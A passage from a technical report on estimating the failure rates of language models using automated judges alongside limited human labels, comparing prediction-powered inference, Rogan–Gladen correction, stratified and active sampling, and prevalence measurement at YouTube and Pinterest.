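This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of λ = 1/(ŝ − f̂), which is about 1.33 for Judge A. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, and the best weight is never above 1. The variance is a parabola in λ that is lowest at the best weight, so raising the weight from 1 to 1/(s − f) can only increase the variance.

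Chen and colleagues put both families in one framework and prove the same ordering for large samples. Unless the judge is perfect, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than plain PPI, and therefore less precise than PPI++ with the best weight. The result requires a random labelled set and a judge with s above f.

Their formulas also imply a simple ratio. In large samples, the Rogan–Gladen variance is (1 + n/N)/ρ² times the PPI++ variance. With a very large judged set, the two variances relative to human labels alone are:

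- PPI++: 1 − ρ²
- Rogan–Gladen: (1 − ρ²)/ρ²

Rogan–Gladen therefore beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, the same condition under which PPI++ would more than halve the number of human labels needed. If the factor-of-two limit described earlier applies to the judge, Rogan–Gladen is never better than ignoring the judge.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations of 2,000 outputs, with human labels on about 20, 100 or 200 of them. The failure rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge was right on 60%, 70% or 80% of both failures and non-failures. With 20 human labels, Rogan–Gladen was noticeably biased. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the true rate more than 90% of the time, but only because they were so wide. When the judge was right 60% of the time, they were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The large-sample ratio is five to nine,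 and the extra width may come from samples in which the estimated s − f was close to zero.

On the Chatbot Arena comparisons described earlier, the Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++.

Lee and colleagues, who recommend Rogan–Gladen, derive the condition for beating human labels alone directly from s and f. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs, the condition gives these ranges:

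| Judge's accuracy on each kind of output | Failure rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 85% or lower | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

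### When the failure rate changes

The advantage of the large weight, λ = 1/(ŝ − f̂), is that h cancels out, so the labelled set affects the estimate only through ŝ and f̂. The labelled set can then have any failure rate, provided that it contains enough of both failures and non-failures.

Lee and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because people often label a set of outputs once, while new outputs keep arriving with different failure rates. Suppose the failure rate is θ_L in the labelled set's pool and θ_J in the judged set's pool. If s and f are the same in both, an estimate with weight λ is off on average by

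(θ_L − θ_J) × [1 − λ(s − f)].

The table shows what happens when people label 200 outputs from a model that fails 20% of the time, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate the failure rate of a model that fails 10% of the time. The judge is Judge A, and its labels are unlimited.

| Method | Weight λ | Standard error with no change in failure rate (points) | Average estimate when the true rate is 10% |
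|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.8 | 20% |
| PPI++ | 0.75 | 1.9 | 14.4% |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 2.0 | 12.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 2.5 | 10% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with s = 0.7 and f = 0.1. They held the judged set's failure rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's rate from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. By the formula above, plain PPI would be off by up to 10 percentage points.

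The argument depends on s and f being the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that evaluators usually use the same judge and prompt on both. But a judge's error rates also depend on the outputs it judges, and a new model's failures may be harder to spot. When failures are rare, a small change in these rates can cause a large relative error in the estimate. If Judge A's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6% on a model with a 1% failure rate, the corrected estimate averages 2.3%.

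An evaluator who labels a fresh random sample from the current pool doesn't need this protection and can use the more precise PPI++. A later section covers changes in error rates and whether evaluators can reuse them across models.

### Intervals and label allocation

To compute their interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary outputs to the counts before applying the variance formula: one caught and one missed failure, one flagged and one passed acceptable output, and about two flagged and two passed outputs in the judged set. This stops the estimated uncertainty in s from dropping to zero when the judge has caught every labelled failure. They also shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. In the example with 200 human labels, the interval is 14.6% to 25.2%.

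They tested the interval with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, split equally between failures and acceptable outputs. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 failure rates, the 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena data for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, coverage was 95% to 99% and the average width was 18 to 27 percentage points.

Because h cancels out, the evaluator can also choose how many failures and acceptable outputs to include in the labelled set. Converted to this report's notation, their rule is

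n₁/n₀ ≈ [p/(1 − p)] × √[(1 − s)/f].

The evaluator first labels a pilot set, such as ten outputs of each kind, to get rough values of s and f. For Judge A at a failure rate of 20%, the rule gives a labelled set that is one-third failures. In their simulations, this split gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

The rule is less useful when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, the rule gives about 33 failures among 300 labels for Judge A, but under the full formula the variance is lowest with only five or six. The numbers differ because the rule uses the flag rate in place of the failure rate. The standard error is about 1.7 or 1.8 points either way.

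Finding 33 failures by random sampling would take about 3,300 human labels, and those labels alone would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Looking for failures only among the outputs the judge flagged would take fewer labels, but the judge would have caught every failure found that way, so its estimated sensitivity would be 100%. The evaluator would have to use planted failures or failures from an older labelled set, and assume that the judge catches them as often as it catches the model's real failures.

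### The noisy hypothesis test

Feng and colleagues use the same error rates to decide whether to certify a model. Let τ be the highest tolerable failure rate. A model exactly at the tolerance would have a flag rate of

p_τ = sτ + f(1 − τ).

The evaluator certifies the model if the observed flag rate is below

p_τ − 1.645 × √[p_τ(1 − p_τ)/N + τ² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − τ)² f(1 − f)/n₀],

with estimates in place of s and f. The subtracted margin should limit the chance of certifying a model at or above the tolerance to 5%.

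For the labelled set of 200 and a tolerance of 25%, p_τ is 23.7% and the threshold is 20.4%. Judge A flagged 20% of the judged set, so the evaluator certifies the model. The corresponding test using only human labels requires a failure rate below about 20%, and the model does not pass because its rate on the labelled set is 24%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times:

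- **Jigsaw** contains online comments with labels for toxicity. Small language models classified the comments, and a failure was a wrong classification.
- **Hate Speech Offensive** contains tweets, with failures defined in the same way.
- **SafeRLHF** contains replies from the language model Alpaca-7B, and a failure was an unsafe reply.

The rate of wrongful certification was broadly in line with the 5% target. With accurate judges, the noisy test certified acceptable models considerably more often than the test using human labels alone. PPI-based tests usually certified them even more often, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept their test's lower power because their method shows the evaluator what kind of errors the judge makes.

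In simulations with s fixed at 95%, raising the false-alarm rate f to 50% removed the noisy test's advantage over human labels alone. The condition ρ² > ½ suggests that at a failure rate of 25%, the advantage would disappear once f reached about 17%.

### The guarantee with few labelled failures

Feng and colleagues describe their control of wrongful certification as a finite-sample guarantee. However, their theorem bounds the risk at 5% plus an error term of order

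1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀.

The theorem does not give the constant that multiplies this term. With three labelled failures, 1/√n₁ is 0.58, so the theorem provides no useful limit. The paper acknowledges that its bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggests exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

For example, if the labelled set contains only one failure, Judge B, which catches a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, has a 20% chance of catching it. If it does, the estimated sensitivity is 100% and the estimated uncertainty in it is zero. With 20,000 judged outputs, the evaluator would then certify any model for which the judge flagged less than about 0.9% of outputs. Judge B would flag about 0.2% of outputs from a model whose true failure rate equals a 1% tolerance, so the evaluator would certify that model. The chance of wrongful certification is therefore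 about 20%, four times the advertised limit. If the labelled set contains no failures, the evaluator can't calculate the sensitivity at all.

Small labelled sets can mislead even when failures are common. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a classifier had a 41% failure rate, above the 30% tolerance. Among 25 labelled outputs, the judge had flagged 9 of the 17 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of 53%. Based on this sample, a model at the tolerance would have a flag rate of 67%. The observed rate was 45%, so the noisy test wrongly certified the classifier, while the human-only test did not. In another sample of 25, only three outputs were failures, and only the human-only test certified the classifier.

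### How sensitive the judge must be

Feng and colleagues also prove a condition for the noisy test to be more powerful than the human-only test when both samples are large:

(s − f)² > [τ² s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − τ)² f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

Consider the most favourable case for false alarms, f = 0. The condition becomes

s/(1 − s) > (τ/θ)²/(1 − θ).

If failures are rare and θ is just below τ, the right-hand side is about 1, so the judge must catch more than half of all failures. Judge B therefore weakens the test, even though all its flags are correct. False alarms raise the share of failures a judge must catch. At a failure rate of 1%, for example, catching 80% of failures is not enough if the judge also flags 1% of acceptable outputs.

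If a model fails at half the tolerable rate, the judge must catch about 80% of failures to meet the condition. The true requirement is probably lower, because the proof uses a slightly too lenient threshold for the human-only test when θ is well below τ.

### What known error rates would be worth

No method in these experiments matched a test given the true values of s and f. As the judged set grows, that test's chance of rejecting an acceptable model falls to zero, while the labelled set still limits the ordinary noisy test.

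Shen and colleagues give a formula for the value of this knowledge. If the evaluator knows s and f exactly and combines both samples in the best way, the label-saving factor is

1 + (N/n)ρ².

With Judge A, a failure rate of 1%, 300 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, this factor is 4.4, compared with 1.11 for PPI++ with the best weight. The factor with known error rates also has no upper limit, because every additional judge label provides information about θ.

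Knowing only a range for s and f can also help. When Feng and colleagues restricted their estimates to ranges that contained the true values, the test rejected fewer acceptable models, especially with fewer than about 50 human labels. They warn that the risk of wrongly certifying a model can exceed 5% if the true values lie outside the assumed ranges.

The same idea can lower the upper bound when reviewers find no failures. If the judge catches at least a share s_min of failures, then p is at least s_min × θ, and

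θ ≤ p/s_min.

In the previous section's example, reviewers found no failures in 300 outputs, and the judge flagged 20 of 20,000. The 95% upper bound on the flag rate is 0.145%. If the judge catches at least half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.29%, compared with 0.99% from the human labels alone. If it catches at least a fifth, the bound is 0.73%.

A clean labelled set cannot support this assumption because it contains no failures to test the judge on. To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least half of failures, an evaluator needs at least five failures, and the judge must catch all of them. To show that it catches at least 80%, the evaluator needs at least 14, and the judge must again catch them all. These failures would have to come from another source and be representative of the failures the evaluator wants to count.

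### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood finds the values of θ, s and f that make the observed data most probable. For yes/no labels, it has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. Shen and colleagues try to improve on it by limiting s and f to plausible ranges.

Let n₁₁ and n₁₀ be the numbers of labelled failures that the judge flagged and passed, and n₀₁ and n₀₀ the corresponding numbers of acceptable outputs. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of flagged and passed outputs in the judged set. The logarithm of the likelihood is

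n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p),

where p = sθ + f(1 − θ). The ranges for s and f come from the labelled set. Starting from the assumption that every value of s is equally likely, the evaluator updates it with the judge's record on the labelled failures and keeps the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. The range for f comes from the labelled acceptable outputs in the same way.

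These ranges keep the estimates from becoming extreme, but will often exclude the true rates. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in exchange for lower variance. To study the trade-off, they analysed a simpler version that fixes s and f at slightly wrong values. In that version, the bias persists however much data the evaluator collects, so the unconstrained method does better once there is enough data.

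Errors in f matter most when failures are rare. Suppose Judge A labels a very large set with a failure rate of 1%. Setting f to 6% when it is really 5% lowers the estimate from 1% to about zero, while setting s one percentage point too high lowers it by only about 0.01 percentage points.

In experiments on Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the constrained method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with the other unstratified methods. Collecting about 10% more human labels would have a similar effect. A second, stratified version divided outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimated separate rates for each. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest reductions when human labels were scarce.

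With only two or three labelled failures, the range for s depends heavily on the starting assumption:

| Labelled failures | Caught by the judge | Allowed range for s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.5% to 87.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% to 96% |
| 3 | 0 | 3% to 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 35% to 84% |
| 3 | 3 | 59% to 97% |

With no labelled failures, there is no evidence about the judge's sensitivity, yet the method still rules out values above 87.5%. The range for f is based on more data but is still too wide to help much. If Judge A flags 15 of 297 acceptable outputs, the method allows values of f from roughly 4% to 7%. With a flag rate of 5.75% and a sensitivity of 80%, that range is consistent with any failure rate from zero to more than 2%.

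These ranges also add no outside information, because they come from the same human labels the likelihood already uses. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse and that the data may barely determine the estimates when there are very few labelled failures.

In the example with 300 clean labels and 20 flags in 20,000, the constrained likelihood is highest at θ = 0, so the method treats all 20 flags as false alarms. Because the allowed sensitivity is below 100%, any real failures among the flags would imply that the judge had missed others, which would make the clean labelled set slightly less likely. If people confirmed even one flag as a failure, the estimate of zero would be wrong.

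### When the judge flags nothing

Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme breakdown in their coffee-ordering study, where the automated gate flagged nothing in a batch with 23 confirmed defects. With p = 0, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

−f/(s − f).

If a judge with s above f flags nothing, the corrected estimate is zero if the judge never raises false alarms and negative otherwise. Assuming a lower sensitivity does not raise the estimate, because there are no flags to scale up. If the judge can never flag this kind of defect, s and f are both zero and the formula is undefined.

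When there are some flags, the correction does give an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed error rates. Zhang and colleagues consider a flag rate of 10%. The implied failure rate ranges from 29%, assuming a sensitivity of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, to 56%, assuming a sensitivity of 18% and no false alarms. They present this only as an illustration. They had not measured the false-alarm rate, and their sensitivity figure was the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, whereas the formula needs the share of individual failures.

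PPI avoids this breakdown if reviewers have labelled a random sample. When the judge flags nothing in either set, p₁ and p₂ are both zero, and the estimate is h, the failure rate the reviewers found.

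## Choosing which outputs people label

Most of the methods so far have people label a random sample. When failures are rare, reviewers then spend nearly all their time on outputs that are plainly acceptable. The evaluator can instead use the judge's labels to choose which outputs people read. This can save a large share of the human labels when failures are rare, even if the judge raises many false alarms, provided that it catches most of the failures.

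### How weighting keeps the estimate unbiased

Suppose that Judge A (s = 0.8, f = 0.05) has labelled a large pool of outputs, 1% of which are failures. The evaluator picks 94 outputs at random from those the judge flagged and 206 from those it passed. Reviewers will find about 13.5 failures on average, or 4.5% of the sample. This is far above the true rate because flagged outputs make up a larger share of the sample than of the pool. To correct this, the evaluator finds the failure rate in each group, multiplies it by the group's share of the pool, and adds the results. On average this gives 0.0575 × 13.9% + 0.9425 × 0.21% = 1%.

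The same idea works when every output has its own chance of selection, π. If people label an output, the evaluator weights its label, Y, by 1/π. The output's average contribution is then π × Y/π = Y. This requires only that every possible failure has some chance of selection. If the evaluator never samples outputs that the judge is sure about, the estimate leaves out every failure among them.

### The best split between flagged and passed outputs

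Let a and b be the true failure rates among flagged and passed outputs, and n_F and n_P the numbers of each that people label. If the judged set is large enough to pin down p, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = p² a(1 − a)/n_F + (1 − p)² b(1 − b)/n_P.

Moving one label from the passed group to the flagged group lowers the first term by about p² a(1 − a)/n_F² and raises the second by about (1 − p)² b(1 − b)/n_P². The split is best when these two changes are equal, which gives

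n_F/n_P = p√[a(1 − a)] / {(1 − p)√[b(1 − b)]}.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels.

For a yes/no judge the result simplifies. The share of outputs that are flagged failures is pa = θs, and the share that are false alarms is p(1 − a) = (1 − θ)f. Substituting these, and the matching expressions for passed outputs, makes θ cancel. The best share of labels to spend on flagged outputs is

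√(sf) / {√(sf) + √[(1 − s)(1 − f)]},

and the label-saving factor is

1 / {√(sf) + √[(1 − s)(1 − f)]}².

For Judge A, √(sf) is 0.2 and √[(1 − s)(1 − f)] is 0.436. The evaluator should therefore use 31% of the labels on flagged outputs, which gives a factor of 1/0.636², or 2.47. Neither the share nor the factor depends on the failure rate. With random labelling, the factor falls from 2.29 at a failure rate of 20% to 1.11 at 1%. Choosing which outputs to label therefore helps little when failures are common, but it more than doubles the factor when only 1% of outputs fail.

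At θ = 1%, 300 labels split this way give a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for 300 random human labels alone. The evaluator does not need to hit the best split exactly:

| Share of labels on flagged outputs (Judge A, θ = 1%) | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|
| 5.75% (random sample) | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.29 |
| 31% (best) | 2.47 |
| 50% | 2.17 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.51 |

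Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs keeps most of the gain. Putting 80% of the labels on flagged outputs loses all of it, because too few labels remain to estimate accurately how many failures the judge missed.

### When the judge misses most failures

The next table compares several judges at a failure rate of 1%:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Factor, random labelling | Factor, best split | Share of labels on flagged outputs |
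|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.17 | 5.26 | 50% |
| 80% | 5% | 1.11 | 2.47 | 31% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.54 | 3.50 | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.19 | 1.67 | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.06 | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% |

For a judge with 5% false alarms, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% hardly helped with random labelling, but it more than doubles the factor when human labels are split in the best way between flagged and unflagged outputs. The flagged group is small, so people can find and discard the false alarms with few labels. Missed failures take many more labels to find because they are scattered through the much larger unflagged group.

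The judge with s = 0.2 and f = 0.05 misses most failures, so about 80% of the variance in the human labels lies among the outputs it passes. Of these, 8 in every 1,000 are failures, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The factor is only 1.06. Even if the evaluator knew the true label of every flagged output without using any human labels, the factor would be 1/[(1 − s)(1 − f)], or 1.32. For judge B, in the last row, a better split doesn't help because the flagged outputs need no checking.

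Unequal sampling also saves fewer labels when the groups are similar. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers two groups in which the human labels vary equally but the judge predicts them with different accuracy. If ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the best split saves at most 12.9% of the human labels compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, it saves barely 2%. For Judge A at θ = 1%, the saving over random labelling is 55%, because the groups differ much more. Human labels vary more than 50 times as much among the outputs Judge A flags as among those it passes, while the unexplained variance in Kim's more extreme example differs by a factor of 4.5.

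The factor of 2.47 describes the typical size of the error, but a textbook interval can still be too narrow. In the example with 206 passed outputs, reviewers find no missed failures 65% of the time. When that happens, the estimated uncertainty about missed failures is zero. Across all samples, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time. The split also doesn't tighten an upper bound, since the 3/n limit applies to 206 passed outputs instead of 300 random ones.

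### Stratified PPI

A judge that gives graded scores allows more than two groups. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* divides the pool into K strata, which are groups of outputs with similar scores, and applies PPI++ within each. If w_k is stratum k's share of the pool, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ w_k [h_k + λ_k(p₂ₖ − p₁ₖ)].

Here h_k is the failure rate that reviewers found in stratum k, p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the judge's average scores on that stratum's labelled and judged outputs, and λ_k is the stratum's own tuning weight.

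Even if people label the same fraction of every stratum and all strata share one λ, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++ with that λ. The two are equal only if the average human label and the average judge score are both the same in every stratum. To do better, the evaluator gives each stratum labels in proportion to

w_k × (standard deviation of Y − λ_k J in the stratum).

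This is Neyman allocation applied to the variation that remains after the judge's correction. The evaluator does not know these standard deviations in advance, so they estimate them from the judge's stated probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the failure-rate estimate is still valid in large samples but less precise.

The researchers tested the method with ten strata on summaries, answers with cited sources, and galaxy images. The table shows the largest reductions in interval width they report, relative to using human labels alone. The label-saving factors are calculated from these reductions.

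| Dataset | Interval narrower with PPI++ | Interval narrower with stratified PPI | Factor, PPI++ | Factor, stratified PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Seahorse) | 10% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Sourced answers (AttributedQA) | 20% | 30% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Galaxies | 25% | 35% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

They also report that, on the summaries, 300 human ratings with this method gave about the same precision as 600 without it. That is a factor of 2 rather than 1.6, so the two figures presumably describe different sample sizes.

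Unequal allocation accounted for about 10 percentage points of the narrowing on the galaxy data. On Chatbot Arena comparisons judged by Gemini Ultra, it helped when there were few labels, but with more labels the allocation became too uneven because the judge's stated confidence did not match its accuracy.

### Active inference

Active inference goes further and gives every output its own chance of being labelled. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, have a model predict the label of all N outputs and then send people mostly to the ones where it is unsure. The estimate is the average, over all N outputs, of

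J + (Y − J) × ξ/π,

where ξ is 1 if people labelled the output and 0 if they did not. An unlabelled output contributes the model's prediction. A labelled one also contributes the model's error, weighted by 1/π. If π is the same everywhere, this is plain PPI.

The variance is

(1/N) × {Var(Y) + E[(Y − J)² (1/π − 1)]}.

Outputs that the model labels correctly add nothing to the second term, however small π is. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error. With a yes/no label, the expected squared error is the chance that the model is wrong.

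For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès use u = 2 × min(c, 1 − c), where c is the model's stated probability that the label is 1. This is proportional to the stated chance of error, not to its square root, which would be optimal in theory. An output with a 1% chance of error is therefore sampled at one twenty-fifth the rate of an output with a 25% chance, when the best ratio would be one fifth. As a result, people label confident predictions less often than they should under the theory.

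The method was tested on survey and protein data, where each 90% interval could be compared with the answer from the full dataset. In every test, close to 90% of the intervals contained that answer.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved relative to human labels alone | Labels saved relative to PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
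| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Protein structure and chemical modification | Over 75% | 20–25% |

The savings in the second column come mostly from good predictions, while the third column isolates the savings from choosing what to label. For the survey and income estimates, the researchers trained the model on half of the available data, and the savings do not account for those labels. When they trained the survey model on only 10 responses, active inference could do worse than random labelling. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses reversed this, and active inference then needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than PPI.

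### One missed failure can dominate the estimate

The danger in all these methods is a failure that the judge confidently passes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, Judge A misses 20 of them, and people can label 300 outputs. Suppose also that the sampling rule relies on the judge and gives each passed output a 0.1% chance of selection. In 98% of studies, people see none of the missed failures, and the estimate is typically about 0.8%. In the other 2%, they find one, which gets a weight of 1,000 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the many small underestimates.

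| Chance of labelling each passed output | Points added by one missed failure | Studies that find at least one | Standard error from missed failures alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 1.41 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 10% | 0.63 |
| 1.5% | 0.67 | 26% | 0.36 |
| 3% (random sample) | 0.33 | 46% | 0.25 |

In the first row, missed failures alone produce a standard error more than twice the 0.57 points from 300 random human labels without a judge. A study that finds none of these failures also has a narrow interval, so its readers get no warning. This probably explains why the selective methods had low coverage on the card-fraud data described earlier.

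The usual remedy is a minimum sampling rate. Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with random sampling:

π_mixed = (1 − τ) × π + τ × n/N.

No output's weight can then exceed 1/τ times its weight in a random sample. With τ = ½ and 300 labels for 10,000 outputs, every output has at least a 1.5% chance of selection, as in the third row of the table. This protection can raise the average of (Y − J)²/π, but with τ = ½ the average is at most twice its value under random sampling or the original rule, whichever is lower. Zrnic and Candès use ½ by default when labels arrive one at a time, and otherwise choose τ from past data if they have any.

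Later work tries to make the sampling rule more reliable. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses the noisy estimates and wide intervals that result from poor uncertainty scores. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) consider only smooth rules and use the data to learn which one gives the lowest variance.

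### How much each step adds

A complete procedure may combine strata, unequal allocation, a correction and a pilot study, so a good overall result does not show which of them helped. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three sets of human preferences between replies, and 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems in AttributedQA, where a failure is an answer that its cited source does not support. People had already labelled everything, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those for the items a method selected, and measure the method's error exactly. In the main comparisons, each method could select a quarter of the items.

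Their reference method sorts outputs into ten strata by score, has people label the same fraction of each, and averages the human labels, weighting each stratum by its size. It uses the scores only to form the strata. Labelling outputs at random without strata gave a mean squared error 1.07 to 1.62 times as high on the preference data and nearly three times as high on one of the question-answering systems. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores.

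**Correction added very little.** With the best possible fixed weight in each stratum, which an evaluator could not know, a PPI-style correction would reduce the reference method's error by a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Weights estimated from the labels sometimes increased the error slightly. Without strata, the same kinds of correction reduced the error by 4% to 38% on the preference data. Strata and corrections mostly use the same information. Once outputs with similar scores are grouped, the scores within each group vary too little for a correction to help much. With a yes/no judge, they don't vary at all, and the weighted average of the two groups is already a form of PPI++.

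**Unequal allocation had large effects in both directions.** Liu and colleagues used the judge's stated probabilities to estimate how much the human labels vary in each stratum, then allocated labels accordingly. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

In the best case, all the answers in each of the five lowest-scoring strata had the same human label, so moving labels elsewhere did not increase the variance. In the worst case, the scorer gave every answer in the top stratum a probability close to 1 of being supported, but people found that 23% were not. The rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, which multiplied its contribution to the variance by about six. Confident errors like these also cause trouble in active inference. Making the stated probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 settings,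 and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

**A pilot study helped only sometimes, and damaged the intervals.** Another way to find the variable strata is to label some outputs first, here at least a fifth of the budget, and use the results to allocate the rest. Allocating by the pilot alone gave larger errors than allocating by the judge's scores for all 19 systems. A half-and-half compromise between the two allocations reduced the error for 17 of the 19, with a median reduction of 7.4%, but it helped in only one of eight settings on the preference data. Coverage also fell:

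| How the evaluator allocates labels after the pilot | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals across 19 systems |
|---|---|
| By the judge's scores | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| Half by scores, half by pilot results | 88.1% to 93.5% |
| By pilot results | 75.2% to 91.2% |

Bias causes part of the shortfall. If a pilot by chance finds little variation in a stratum, that stratum gets few further labels, so the unrepresentative pilot labels dominate its average. Liu and colleagues also tried a way of combining the labels that removes this bias, but coverage was still only 85% to 93%. The remaining problem was the estimated variance. A typical study's estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true value, although occasional very large estimates made it correct on average. When the researchers used the true variance instead, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

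The robust version of active inference beat random labelling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple stratified average for only four. A version of the original active inference method with a hard limit on labels beat the stratified average for seven. The robust version controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs.

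A more precise estimate for each system did not always give a better ranking. With 100 labels per system, allocating labels by the judge's scores picked the wrong system as best in 14.2% of trials, while using equal fractions did so in 10.1%.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting by labelling the same fraction of outputs in each of five to ten score strata, with no correction. This is good advice when failures are common. For Judge A at a failure rate of 20%, the best split saves only about 8% of the labels that random labelling with PPI++ would need, which is too little to justify the risk of a bad allocation. At a failure rate of 1%, the best split saves 55%, so unequal allocation is worth attempting, with a minimum sampling rate for outputs the judge passed.

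### Rare violations on YouTube and Pinterest

Online platforms faced this problem before language-model evaluators did. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Yi Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimated the share of videos that break its rules. An estimate within 20% of the true rate takes about 100 violating videos, but random samples often contained none of the rarer kinds. So YouTube sampled videos in proportion to √g, where g is the chance of a violation at the video's classifier score. To estimate the share of views that went to violating videos, it multiplied √g by each video's share of views. Human reviewers labelled the sample, and the calculation assumed that they were always right.

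This more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the intervals by over 30%, so about half as many labels would give the same precision. YouTube estimated g from past samples. If no previously sampled video in a score range broke the rules, the estimated g was zero and the system would never sample that range again. Uploaders could also learn to make violations that the classifier scored as safe. Mixing in some ordinary random sampling protected against both problems.

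In a small simulation with 1,000 labels, some samples had no violations in the low-risk group. In those samples, the estimated standard error was 40% too small on average. In a second simulation, textbook confidence intervals performed poorly with fewer than about 100,000 labels. YouTube used a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which does not shrink to zero width when a group contains no violations.

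Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to violating content. Each item's sampling weight is

(number of views) × (risk score^γ + ε),

where γ sets how strongly the system favours risky items and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. With γ = 1, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

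In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of about 0.5%, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made 20% of the sample violations, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate. The floor ε, set to one millionth, gave every item some chance of being selected but was far too small to limit the weights.

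Unlike YouTube, Pinterest uses a language model to label outputs, and people check only a subsample. The weighting removes the bias from unequal sampling, but the result estimates the language model's flag rate, not the true violation rate. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate is 0.1%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The human-checked subsample comes from the same weighted sampling design, so it could also support a PPI correction.

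The same substitution affects methods that search for very rare failures by steering a language model towards them. Such a method might draw outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average of human labels on these outputs would be an unbiased estimate of θ, but with a judge's labels it is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs. With a true failure rate of 0.01%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that flag rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. To estimate θ, people need to label a random subsample of both the flagged and the passed outputs, and their labels need the same probability weights.

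## When the guarantee does not hold

PPI's guarantee needs no assumptions about the judge's accuracy, but it depends on how the evaluator collected the labels. The evaluator has to get correct human labels for a random sample of outputs from the model under test, and has to finalize the judge without using that labelled sample. Breaking any of these conditions can bias the estimate or make the interval too narrow, and the reported numbers usually still look normal.

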